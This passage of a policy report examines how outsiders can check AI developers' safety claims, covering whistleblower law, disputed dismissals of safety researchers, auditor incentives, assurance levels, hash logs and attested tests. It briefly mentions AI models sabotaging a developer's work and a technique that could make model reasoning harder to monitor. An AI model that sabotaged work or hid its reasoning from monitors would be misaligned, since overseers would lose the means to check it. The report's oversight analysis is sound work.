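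The law protects whistleblowers least well against retaliation. In the frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied, 82% of the employees whose names became known said they were fired, quit under duress or lost much of their former role. Those were large frauds that became public, so the figure may not apply to smaller complaints. Even an employee who wins under a law like section 211 may wait years for back pay, and potential employers can find her name in the meantime.

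Much of what employees at AI developers could lose by speaking out is equity. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had made departing employees sign agreements not to criticise it or risk losing equity they had already earned. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

A reward could offset some of this, but AI laws offer none. Even if California paid 30% of SB 53's maximum fine, the employee would get $300,000, possibly less than a year's pay at a leading developer. An employee with evidence that a false safety claim misled investors might earn more by reporting to the SEC, which pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects when sanctions exceed $1 million.

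### Channels for AI employees

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague in a similar role who has authority to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. A materially false statement that a model complied with the safety framework would break the law. SB 53 divides the burden of proof as section 211 does.

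Large developers must also run an internal channel that accepts anonymous reports. They must give the person who made a report monthly updates on the investigation and any response. Officers and directors receive the reports and responses at least quarterly, except that executives accused of wrongdoing do not receive the reports about themselves. If OpenAI had had such a channel in 2022, and an employee had used it, the directors could have learned about the disputed launch in India without a chance conversation after a meeting.

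Anonymity is harder to preserve in a small team. The NRC does not publish separate allegation figures for most small licensees because a licensee might work out who complained. If only four people at Corvane ran the biology tests, an anonymous note about those tests would probably have come from one of them.

SB 53's whistleblower protections exclude contractors, though an earlier version of the bill covered them. Contractors may be the best-placed witnesses. For example, the contractors on Anthropic's human feedback platforms used models without the biological filters for almost a year, and some could have noticed that the models answered dangerous questions. SB 53 also excludes ordinary salespeople, but California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government or a superior. That law does not cover genuinely independent contractors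 either.

In November 2025 the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool through which anyone with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected violations of the AI Act. People can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous, and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has applied to reports of violations of the act, protecting contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. Someone in San Francisco could use the tool, but the directive would probably be little help if an American company dismissed them there.

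The United States has no federal equivalent to SB 53's protections. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with supporters from both parties and a matching bill in the House. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, provide for reinstatement and double back pay, and prevent companies from using contracts to waive these rights. It would protect reports about violations of federal law and about a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger. It might not protect an employee who reports a lie about a skipped review but cannot connect the lie to either. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

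| Channel | Whom it protects | Who can receive a report | What the person hears back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear rules | Employees of licensees, applicants and contractors | Employer, NRC, Congress | Acknowledgement, updates and the result |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks | Attorney General, federal authorities, superiors, some colleagues | Monthly updates from large developers on internal reports |
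| EU AI Act and whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, former staff and applicants | Employer, AI Office, national authorities | Updates and questions through the AI Office's inbox |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (bill) | Employees and contractors, current and former | Employer, regulators, Justice Department, Congress | No specific duty to reply |

### A public warning from Anthropic

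Researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that his post had more than 115 million views and that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested. Coxon argued that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation.

Jacob Coxon was due to testify on October 5 before the New York City Council, which was considering a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Council Speaker Julie Menin had invited him and urged other AI whistleblowers to come forward. Representatives of large AI companies were also due to appear.

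Coxon's sacrifice makes it easier to believe he is sincere, but it is not evidence that any particular statement by Anthropic was false. Fortune (2026) criticised him for offering no emails, screenshots or specific incidents in which leaders ignored a warning. A public hearing suits a general warning like his. A tester who knows that someone deleted a failed run would do better to give a regulator the date and run number, because the regulator can then demand the log before the company deletes it.

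### The dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the attack independently. Wang helped lead the work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough.

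OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several clear violations of its information policies. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack. On October 9, it added that a "thorough investigation" had preceded its decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the findings or described the specific violations.

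The researchers had replied the day before in a letter to three of OpenAI's oversight bodies, including the Safety Advisory Group. In Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied having knowingly gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Their individual accounts differ:

- **Korbak** says that OpenAI told him, orally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. The letter says that he tried to follow the policies of the time, which the company was still developing during the investigation.
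- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI reasoning readable enough to monitor. He says OpenAI told him that he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". According to the letter, he worked in coordination with directors and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.
- **Wang** says the reason she got was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting. The letter says that she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it, that the department failed to do so, and that the executive's messages appeared in her own inbox without a clear distinction. When she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

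In the letter, the three also respond to two rumours. The first is that they were the source for a September 1 article in The Information about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. They deny this and argue that the article harmed their own work. The second is that they had shared a board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it.

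*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026), a column by three supporters of AI whistleblowers, points to the timing of the dismissals. On September 12, Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators "a great idea." On September 29, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals became public two days later. The column treats them as a reversal of that promise, but the timing fits equally well with an investigation that happened to end that week.

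The two sides may be describing some of the same acts. If Korbak gave METR information without permission, OpenAI could call this mishandling sensitive information, while he could call it talking to the evaluator. The public evidence does not settle whether he had permission. The allegation about Wang concerns email access, not evaluators. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in protecting details of a cyberattack and of unreleased models, but because it refuses to name the violations, the only detailed explanations outsiders can assess are those of the three researchers.

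METR should hold its own copies of whatever Korbak sent it, so OpenAI does not control all the evidence. An independent reviewer could compare those messages with the written policies in force when he sent them and with his managers' instructions to him. The reviewer could also check Wang's account against the IT department's record of her requests.

OpenAI faced a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had removed sensitive material from a safety document and shared it with three outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI said the concerns he had raised internally and with the board did not lead to his departure.

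### Talking to evaluators and leaking

None of the three researchers has publicly accused OpenAI of lying about a safety review. Their case is relevant because outside evaluators rely on employees for information that isn't in the prepared files. If METR asks whether a failed test is missing from a summary, an employee who fears for his job may send the question to the legal department instead of answering it.

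Whistleblower laws may not protect that contact. SB 53 does not list private evaluators among the people who can receive a protected report, and answering an evaluator's routine question may not count as reporting a violation. So even if Korbak's account is accurate, he might have no claim under SB 53. He would have a stronger case if he could show that he was dismissed partly because he had also told a superior about a violation or a serious danger.

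Whether a disclosure is a leak depends on what the employee shared, what permission they had, and who received it. Suppose Corvane appoints an engineer to work with an evaluator. The evaluator asks which version of C5 took the biology tests, and the engineer sends the identifier, as her job requires. If she also describes the design of an unreleased model that the evaluator did not ask about, Corvane has good reason to object, even though the recipient is the same and she means well.

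The difficult cases lie between these two. To explain why monitoring missed a dangerous action, an employee might have to describe part of a secret training method. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Such a rule could let the named contact answer any question about which tests were run, on which version, and with what result. For attack instructions and unreleased designs, it could require a particular person to approve or refuse disclosure within a day and to give a written reason for any refusal. The evaluator would receive a copy of the rule at the start and could report a refusal as a gap in its evidence.

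A developer would still need to be able to dismiss a contact who broke that rule. It could make the dismissal more credible by giving its reasons in writing and letting a board committee examine the evidence beforehand. The evaluator could also keep a second contact inside the company, so that it could continue asking questions if the first was dismissed.

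## Outside reviewers and what makes them truthful

Even an evaluator with good contacts inside a developer may hesitate to publish bad news if the developer chose it, pays it and can replace it. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured how much this matters in a two-year experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. The experiment is the best evidence available on how to make outside reviewers truthful.

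### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, whose team visited for about a day in each of three seasons and measured pollutants in the air and wastewater. The rules were strict on paper: audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate. Factories paid only about $480 for an audit on average, while the work cost about $800 at a typical textile plant, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

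The researchers and the regulator changed the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random. There were four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-test 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
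- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the re-tests. The least accurate quarter of auditors received about $700 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the most accurate half $1,050.

The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the engineers re-tested a sample of those plants too, without warning the auditors that this might happen.

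Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particles in smoke, but re-tests found that 59% exceeded it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the re-tests. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant. The new system cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

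Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The plants' average pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings normally vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and the drop shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which seldom cut off the electricity of a plant slightly over the limit but often took such drastic steps against plants at more than ten times the limit.

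The experiment tested the four changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise the bonus separately. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years if, for example, the re-testers began to collude with the auditors.

### What carries over to AI

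Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay into a fund run by a regulator or an industry body, which would then pay the reviewers.

Random assignment is harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had dozens of certified audit firms, because only a handful of organisations can assess a frontier model. A reviewer also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor has to invest in learning about a client. An outside body could pick a developer's reviewer from a short list for, say, three years, and the developer could not dismiss the reviewer for an unwelcome finding.

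Re-tests would work for a safety review's factual findings but not for its judgments about risk. Two teams measuring the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers, and two teams reviewing Corvane should agree on whether its review body met on May 3 and which weights it considered. But they might honestly disagree about whether C5 could help someone build a weapon, so a bonus for agreeing with the re-test would encourage reviewers to guess each other's opinions. Pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on the factual findings.

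A 20% re-test rate would also be too low for AI reviewers. If an auditor in Gujarat invented ten readings, the engineers had about an 89% chance of re-testing at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An AI reviewer might have three clients and write a false report about one. At the same rate, the reviewer would have an 80% chance of avoiding a re-check of that report. With so few reports, a second team could re-check some facts in every one.

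A regulator could also test reviewers by planting errors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which the person paying the monitor secretly changes something and sees whether the monitor reports it. For instance, with the chief executive's permission, a regulator could add to Corvane's files a sign-off that lists the wrong model version.

The plants cleaned up because an accurate report could lead to a serious penalty. A truthful review of an AI developer may change little if nobody acts on the findings.

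### What a compliance review examines

Homewood and colleagues compare six types of organisation that could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework: the Big Four accounting firms, AI evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, management consultants, AI audit firms, security audit firms and law firms. The accountants know how to check compliance and protect secrets but have little experience of frontier AI. Evaluators have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses, so Homewood and colleagues favour teams that combine the two. Law firms are skilled at interviewing staff, and legal privilege can protect their findings from disclosure, which is a drawback for anyone outside the company who wants to know the result.

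The paper sorts the information a reviewer could use into four kinds:

- **Structural** information describes how the company intends to govern itself. It includes organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers.
- **Procedural** information, such as internal reports and approval emails, documents how the company puts those intentions into practice.
- **Operational** information comes from watching the work and talking to staff. A reviewer might sit in on meetings or follow one release from start to finish.
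- **Technical** information comes from the models and the systems around them, including test results, monitoring tools and logs.

A reviewer limited to structural information would probably miss most false claims about a review. If a secretary made up the minutes of a meeting, the reviewer would read them and mark the requirement as met. Approval emails might raise doubts, and interviewing a supposed participant could expose the fabrication.

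Homewood and colleagues describe three levels of outside review, from least to most ambitious. In a minimalist review, an accounting firm reads structural documents at a time the company chooses, and the company announces only that a review took place. A more ambitious review happens every year and adds an evaluator, internal documents and staff interviews. The company delays certain releases if it has broken its rules in a few key areas, publishes the overall result, and shares a summary privately with customers and officials. A comprehensive review uses all four kinds of information and a detailed list of checks, and the company publishes the summary. They consider the first two levels within reach of leading developers.

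The minimalist version could do more harm than good. The company could claim that "outside experts have reviewed our safety process," and a customer may take that to mean much more than an accountant reading board minutes. The company could also time the review for a month when its records were in order. Misleading people would be harder if the reviewer wrote the public summary and listed the records it requested but didn't receive.

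### Turning one promise into checks

Frameworks often contain promises too vague to check. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, which the company could satisfy without asking anyone. They recommend stating when such input is required. They also suggest translating each promise into controls, specific practices that a reviewer can mark as present or absent.

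Suppose Corvane promises in its framework that "no model above threshold X is released without sign-off", where X is a score of 70% on a biology test. The reviewer and Corvane have to agree on what these words mean before the reviewer looks at any records. They might define "model" as a particular set of weights, "released" as including use by employees and partners, and "sign-off" as a decision by named members of the review body before the release. The promise then becomes five controls.

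| Control | What the reviewer examines | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Every version has a dated decision on whether it exceeds X | All versions in the deployment log, matched with the decisions | A missing decision, or one made after release |
| Staff run the full test on the version they plan to release | Raw answers, all test runs and the identifier of the weights | Results from another version, or unexplained gaps |
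| Named members of the review body sign before release | The signed decision, calendar entries and an interview with a signatory | A late or missing signature, or one for another version |
| The release system blocks versions above X that lack sign-off | An attempt to release a harmless dummy marked as above X | The system releases the dummy |
| Someone confirms each month that the conditions of approval still hold | The history of changes to filters and access settings | A lapsed condition that nobody recorded |

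Suppose the deployment log lists 64 versions, of which 12 scored above X. Ten of those 12 have a valid sign-off, one has a signature dated two days after release, and one has no signature. The reviewer should report that ten out of 12 had a valid sign-off, rather than write "broadly compliant", which would hide the version that nobody approved. The reviewer should also describe the two exceptions and ask Corvane to explain them.

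The reviewer should also check how many versions scored just below the threshold. In Gujarat, a cluster of readings just under the limit was a sign that readings had been made up. If many of Corvane's models scored 68% or 69%, its testers might have been repeating the test until they got a score that needed no sign-off. With only 52 versions, the cluster could also be chance, but the log of repeated runs would help the reviewer tell which explanation is right.

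Agreeing on the controls in advance makes it harder for a company to reinterpret its rule later. If OpenAI and an outside reviewer had written a control for the safeguards rule before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, they would have had to decide whether the rule applied only to models with long-range autonomy. But a company that drafts its own controls can make them easier to meet than the original promise, so the reviewer should report any part of the promise that the controls leave out.

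### Four levels of assurance

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors state how much confidence each audit justifies. They define four AI Assurance Levels. The costs in the table are their rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it can detect | What it may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Tests one system for a few weeks or months, reads selected documents and largely accepts the company's statements | Obvious dangers, and glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
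| 2: moderate | Spends months repeating some internal tests, reading decision records and interviewing staff | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and broken procedures in the areas examined | Sophisticated fraud; problems in areas it did not sample | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Monitors the company for years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
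| 4: very high | Verifies continuously, with several independent teams and checks built into the hardware | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, it described level 3 as very difficult at best and level 4 as infeasible, but said heavy investment might make them possible during 2027.

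Lower-level audits can therefore miss lies. If Corvane's head of product signed a statement that the review body had approved C5, a level 1 auditor would probably accept it. A level 2 auditor would read the decision record and might find that it concerned an earlier version. But if several people at Corvane agreed to hide a model from the auditor, only the two highest levels would offer a good chance of finding it.

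An accurate audit can also mislead readers about the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues describe developers running many versions at once, including research models and special versions for customers, while an auditor examines the best-behaved product. A company may also change a filter or give a model a new tool after the audit ends. They therefore want an audit's conclusions to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, Corvane could not keep citing an audit of C5 after an engineer switched off the biology filter.

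Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they stand to gain if developers buy more audits. But they openly acknowledge how little the cheaper audits can find.

### What reviewers have been allowed to see

By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, had committed to outside compliance reviews. Homewood and colleagues record the commitments but describe no completed review at either company. The outside assessments of Anthropic's risk reports published in 2026 mostly concern adequacy, not compliance. A company that has promised a compliance review should publish the reviewer's name and a date for the result. Otherwise, outsiders cannot tell whether the review is in progress or has not been commissioned.

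Most outside work at the end of 2025 consisted of testing models, according to Brundage and colleagues. Evaluators often had days or a few weeks, and most had only the access of an ordinary user. METR and Apollo Research had gone further. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of in such work consisted of some internal documents, the models' written reasoning, versions trained not to refuse requests, private assurances from the company and one staff interview.

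METR also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would sabotage its work. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at level 1. In a related analysis, METR read an unredacted safety document and could then say publicly whether the redactions in the published version were reasonable. This helps catch bad results omitted from the published version, but only if the company had included them in the unredacted one.

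In METR's 2026 work on Anthropic's risk reports and the Hugging Face attack, the developers still decided what to open to outsiders.

Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must obtain independent evaluations if they can find qualified assessors. Signing is voluntary, and Meta was among the companies that had not signed by January 2026.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six AI companies announced a voluntary accord on what the administration calls "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry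 accord* (Robles, 2026). *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was also considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have since accepted. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

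The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments on Stan's list specifies which records they may see, what level of assurance they should provide or whether anyone will publish their findings. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a minimal review.

The order of the deadlines is also awkward, because companies are to hire auditors a month before their minimum standards are due. An auditor may have to agree to a fee and a scope without knowing what it will check. But an auditor that starts early could point out standards that are too vague to test while the company can still change them.

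Each company hires its own auditor, much as the factories in Gujarat did. The accord may still work better than the Gujarat system did, because six famous companies and their auditors will attract more scrutiny than a textile plant, and a large accounting firm has a reputation to lose. But Duflo and colleagues caution that reputation has not reliably kept reports honest even in American markets with only a few large auditors. The administration could reduce the conflict of interest without a new law by asking the six companies to pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors.

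### Evaluators inside the company

The "employee-like access" that Altman endorsed in September 2026 resembles the third level of auditing described by Brundage and colleagues. At that level, auditors would follow training and release decisions as they happened, read relevant internal messages and interview anyone they needed to.

An evaluator who works in Corvane's offices could notice at the time that a release had skipped its review, instead of finding it in a log the next year. She might also hear about it from a colleague, much as the OpenAI director Tasha McCauley heard about the launch in India. A visiting auditor who sees only prepared files is unlikely to have such a conversation.

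An embedded evaluator may come to think like the people around her, which is why the US nuclear regulator limits how long its resident inspectors stay at one plant. Duflo and colleagues mention psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot remain impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But in their own study, the same audit firms became more truthful when their incentives changed. An embedded evaluator should therefore have an outside employer and a fixed term, and a second team should sometimes repeat her checks.

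### Objections to outside review

Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, because a reviewer's notes could reveal security weaknesses or training methods, and stolen weights would be a disaster. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020, though it does not show how many reviewers caused. Other industries limit the risk by having reviewers read documents in a supervised room, recording every file they open, and giving each reviewer only the material needed for one task. To check whether someone approved C5 before its release, a reviewer mainly needs dates, signatures and version identifiers, which reveal few secrets.

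Cost is a weak objection to audits for the largest companies. In the earlier example, Corvane earned an extra $2 million for each day it launched early, so a $1 million audit would equal half a day of that profit. Staff time and delays could cost more than the fee. The objection is stronger for small developers, since some of the expense is the same whatever the size of the company. They could begin with a few controls on their most capable models.

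The shortage of competent reviewers is more serious. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluation. METR had about 21 to 50 employees and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. If all six companies in the accord wanted thorough reviews in the same month, these organisations would struggle to provide them. Accountants could match release logs with sign-offs, leaving the specialists free to judge whether the tests were sound. Brundage and colleagues also want an official "auditor of auditors", like the body that oversees accounting firms in the United States, to keep rapid growth from filling the field with weak reviewers.

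Reviewers can depend on a developer even if they take no money from it. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report may not get early access to the next model, and without access it has little to evaluate. Paying reviewers from a central fund would not solve this. A contract or law would also need to guarantee them access to the next several models and let the developer withdraw that access only for a proven security breach. Brundage and colleagues suggest insurers, customers in high-stakes industries or an industry levy as other sources of money, but do not choose among them because there is little evidence on which works best. They recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

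Staff may also hold back. Homewood and colleagues list as reasons fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues, a wish to keep their high pay, and doubt that speaking up will change anything. Employees may also worry about breaking confidentiality agreements, or that a frank answer will become evidence against the company in a lawsuit. OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a researcher who dealt with METR probably added to these fears, whatever the reasons for it. But Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which employees told auditors about problems they had kept from senior management.

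Private interviews and anonymous surveys help, but they help less in a small team. A reviewer could avoid exposing any one of the four people who ran Corvane's biology tests by interviewing all four, asking each the same questions, and requesting the complete logs regardless of their answers.

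## Technical checks that tie a review to the model in use

A reviewer can interview everyone who tested Corvane's model C5 and read every log, and still not know whether customers are using the version they tested. If Corvane trained C5 for two more weeks after the review and released the result under the same name, customers would still see "C5". An engineer with the files for both versions could tell them apart in minutes by comparing their cryptographic hashes.

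### From a hash to a review record

A cryptographic hash is a short code that a public formula calculates from a file. One common formula, SHA-256, produces 64 characters whatever the size of the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change gives a completely different one. For example, the hash of "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" begins with d7a8fbb3, but with a full stop added at the end, it begins with ef537f25. No one has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, or to reconstruct a model from its hash. A developer can therefore publish the hash of a secret model without revealing its weights.

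Corvane could build a review record for C5 in five steps:

1. Engineers calculate separate hashes for the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message), the filters and their settings, and the test code and questions.
2. They add the test scores, a hash of the model's full answers, and the review body's decision with its conditions.
3. The head of testing signs the results, and the members of the review body sign the decision. A digital signature requires a secret key that only the signer should have, and anyone can check it with a matching public key.
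4. Corvane hashes the signed record and sends this hash to an outside time-stamping service, which signs it with the date and time. This shows that the record existed by then.
5. Corvane publishes the hash in an append-only log, a list that accepts new entries but exposes any change to old ones.

The record should also contain a long random number. Otherwise an outsider who knew most of the contents could hash one version with "approved" and one with "rejected" and see which matched.

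The log exposes changes because each entry depends on the one before it. If *R*ₙ is the hash of the *n*th record and *t*ₙ is its time stamp, the hash of the entry is

*H*ₙ = hash(*H*ₙ₋₁, *R*ₙ, *t*ₙ).

A change to entry 42 changes its hash, which changes the hash of entry 43, and so on to the end of the log. If Corvane had the only copy, it could hide a change by recalculating all the affected hashes. Regulators, reviewers or competitors therefore need to keep their own copies of the published hashes and compare them from time to time.

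### Four attempts to cheat the log

Suppose part of Corvane's log looks like this. The public sees everything except the third column, and the hashes are shortened.

| Entry | Date | Record behind the entry | Entry hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | April 20 | C4 Mini, weights 18ac…, approved | 90d2… |
| 42 | May 4 | C5, weights 7f3a…, failed two of eleven biology tests, approved with a biology filter | b61e… |
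| 43 | May 30 | C5 Voice, weights d904…, approved | 2c75… |

In June, Corvane releases another model, C6, without a review. When a journalist asks about it in August, managers write a review record and date it June 1. But the next free place in the log is entry 58, which the time-stamping service dates August 12. To insert the record after entry 43, they would have to recalculate all the later hashes, and the new hashes would not match the copies held outside the company.

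An investigator with access to the servers can expose a swapped version just as easily. She hashes the weights used to serve customers and gets e06b…, while the record for C5 lists 7f3a…. This proves the files differ, but she would have to ask Corvane why.

If a manager edits the C5 record to show eleven passes, its hash will no longer match the one in entry 42. An investigator who asks for the record and hashes it will find the mismatch.

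The log does not protect against a tester who enters eleven passes on May 3 even though C5 failed two of the tests. His signature is genuine, the date is correct, and the record will always match its hash. An audit trail like those the FDA requires has the same weakness. The signature would help show who was responsible, but investigators would need other evidence to discover that the results were false.

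Corvane could also log two records for C5, one with a bad result and one with a good result, and show investigators only the good one. Investigators therefore need the right to open every entry. The completeness check, which starts from the list of releases, covers models with no entry.

None of this says anything about quality. A record of three easy questions can have a perfect hash, signature and time stamp.

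No large developer appears to publish records like these for its safety reviews. The records would be particularly easy to check if the developer lets people download its weights, because anyone could hash the download and compare the result with the reviewed version's hash.

### Tests inside secure hardware

Secure hardware can make it much harder to invent a test result. Some chips can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that the operating system cannot read or alter. The chip measures the software it loads and signs a report of those measurements, called an attestation. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so someone can check it remotely.

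*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test designed around this. The developer sends encrypted weights to the sealed area, and the auditor sends encrypted test code and questions. The test runs there and produces a single overall result, and neither side sees the other's material. The hardware signs a statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, code and questions, and the statement goes into a public log. A tester at Corvane could not turn two failures into passes, because the chip signs the result and he does not have its key.

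The design also includes a second sealed area, which loads the model for customers only if its hash matches the audited model's. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the audited model and the test result. Schnabl and colleagues point out that this would also prevent honest mistakes, such as deploying the wrong version.

Their prototype was slow and expensive. It ran a compressed version of Meta's eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's secure hardware, using 500 prompts from each of three tests. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on a similar processor without the sealed area and $0.12 on a graphics chip. It handled 1.84 tokens a second, while the graphics chip handled 202. At these rates, Corvane's biology test, with about 100 million tokens of answers, would cost $5,800 and take one such machine 629 days.

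Most of the extra cost came from using an ordinary processor, and newer graphics chips have their own secure mode. Cai, Shi and colleagues ran another Llama model of the same size on an Nvidia H100 with and without secure mode in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Secure mode reduced output by less than 3% with 64 requests at once and by about 15% with one request at a time. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the overhead at under 7% for a model of this size and near zero for one with 70 billion parameters.

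The 2025 prototype's designers also noted that secure graphics chips could not yet work together on one model, which ruled out the largest systems. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can encrypt the links between them and attest to the whole group, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Cost is therefore no longer a strong reason for frontier developers to refuse attested tests.

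A bigger problem is that everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack such hardware. Schnabl and colleagues rely on encrypted memory to stop an attacker with physical access to the machine, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* cautions that these environments are not secure by design against physical attack. A developer with its own data centre has that access. The test would be more convincing if it ran on machines in someone else's building or on chips from two manufacturers, although with two kinds of chip, a flaw in either could leak the weights.

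### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its secret inputs. It relies on mathematics instead of a trusted chip. Corvane would first publish a commitment to C5's weights, which fixes them as a hash does. It could then prove that the committed weights produced a particular answer to a particular question.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores. It combines proofs of a model's individual answers into a certificate that a model with fixed, private weights achieved a stated score on public questions. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) has a similar design for language models, in which an auditor sees the test sequences, the commitment and the claimed score, but not the weights. Both use public test material, but a test of weapons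 knowledge would often need secret questions.

Cryptographic proofs of inference used to take too long to be practical for large models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter Llama model with zkLLM, a system from 2024. Two systems from November 2026 are much faster.

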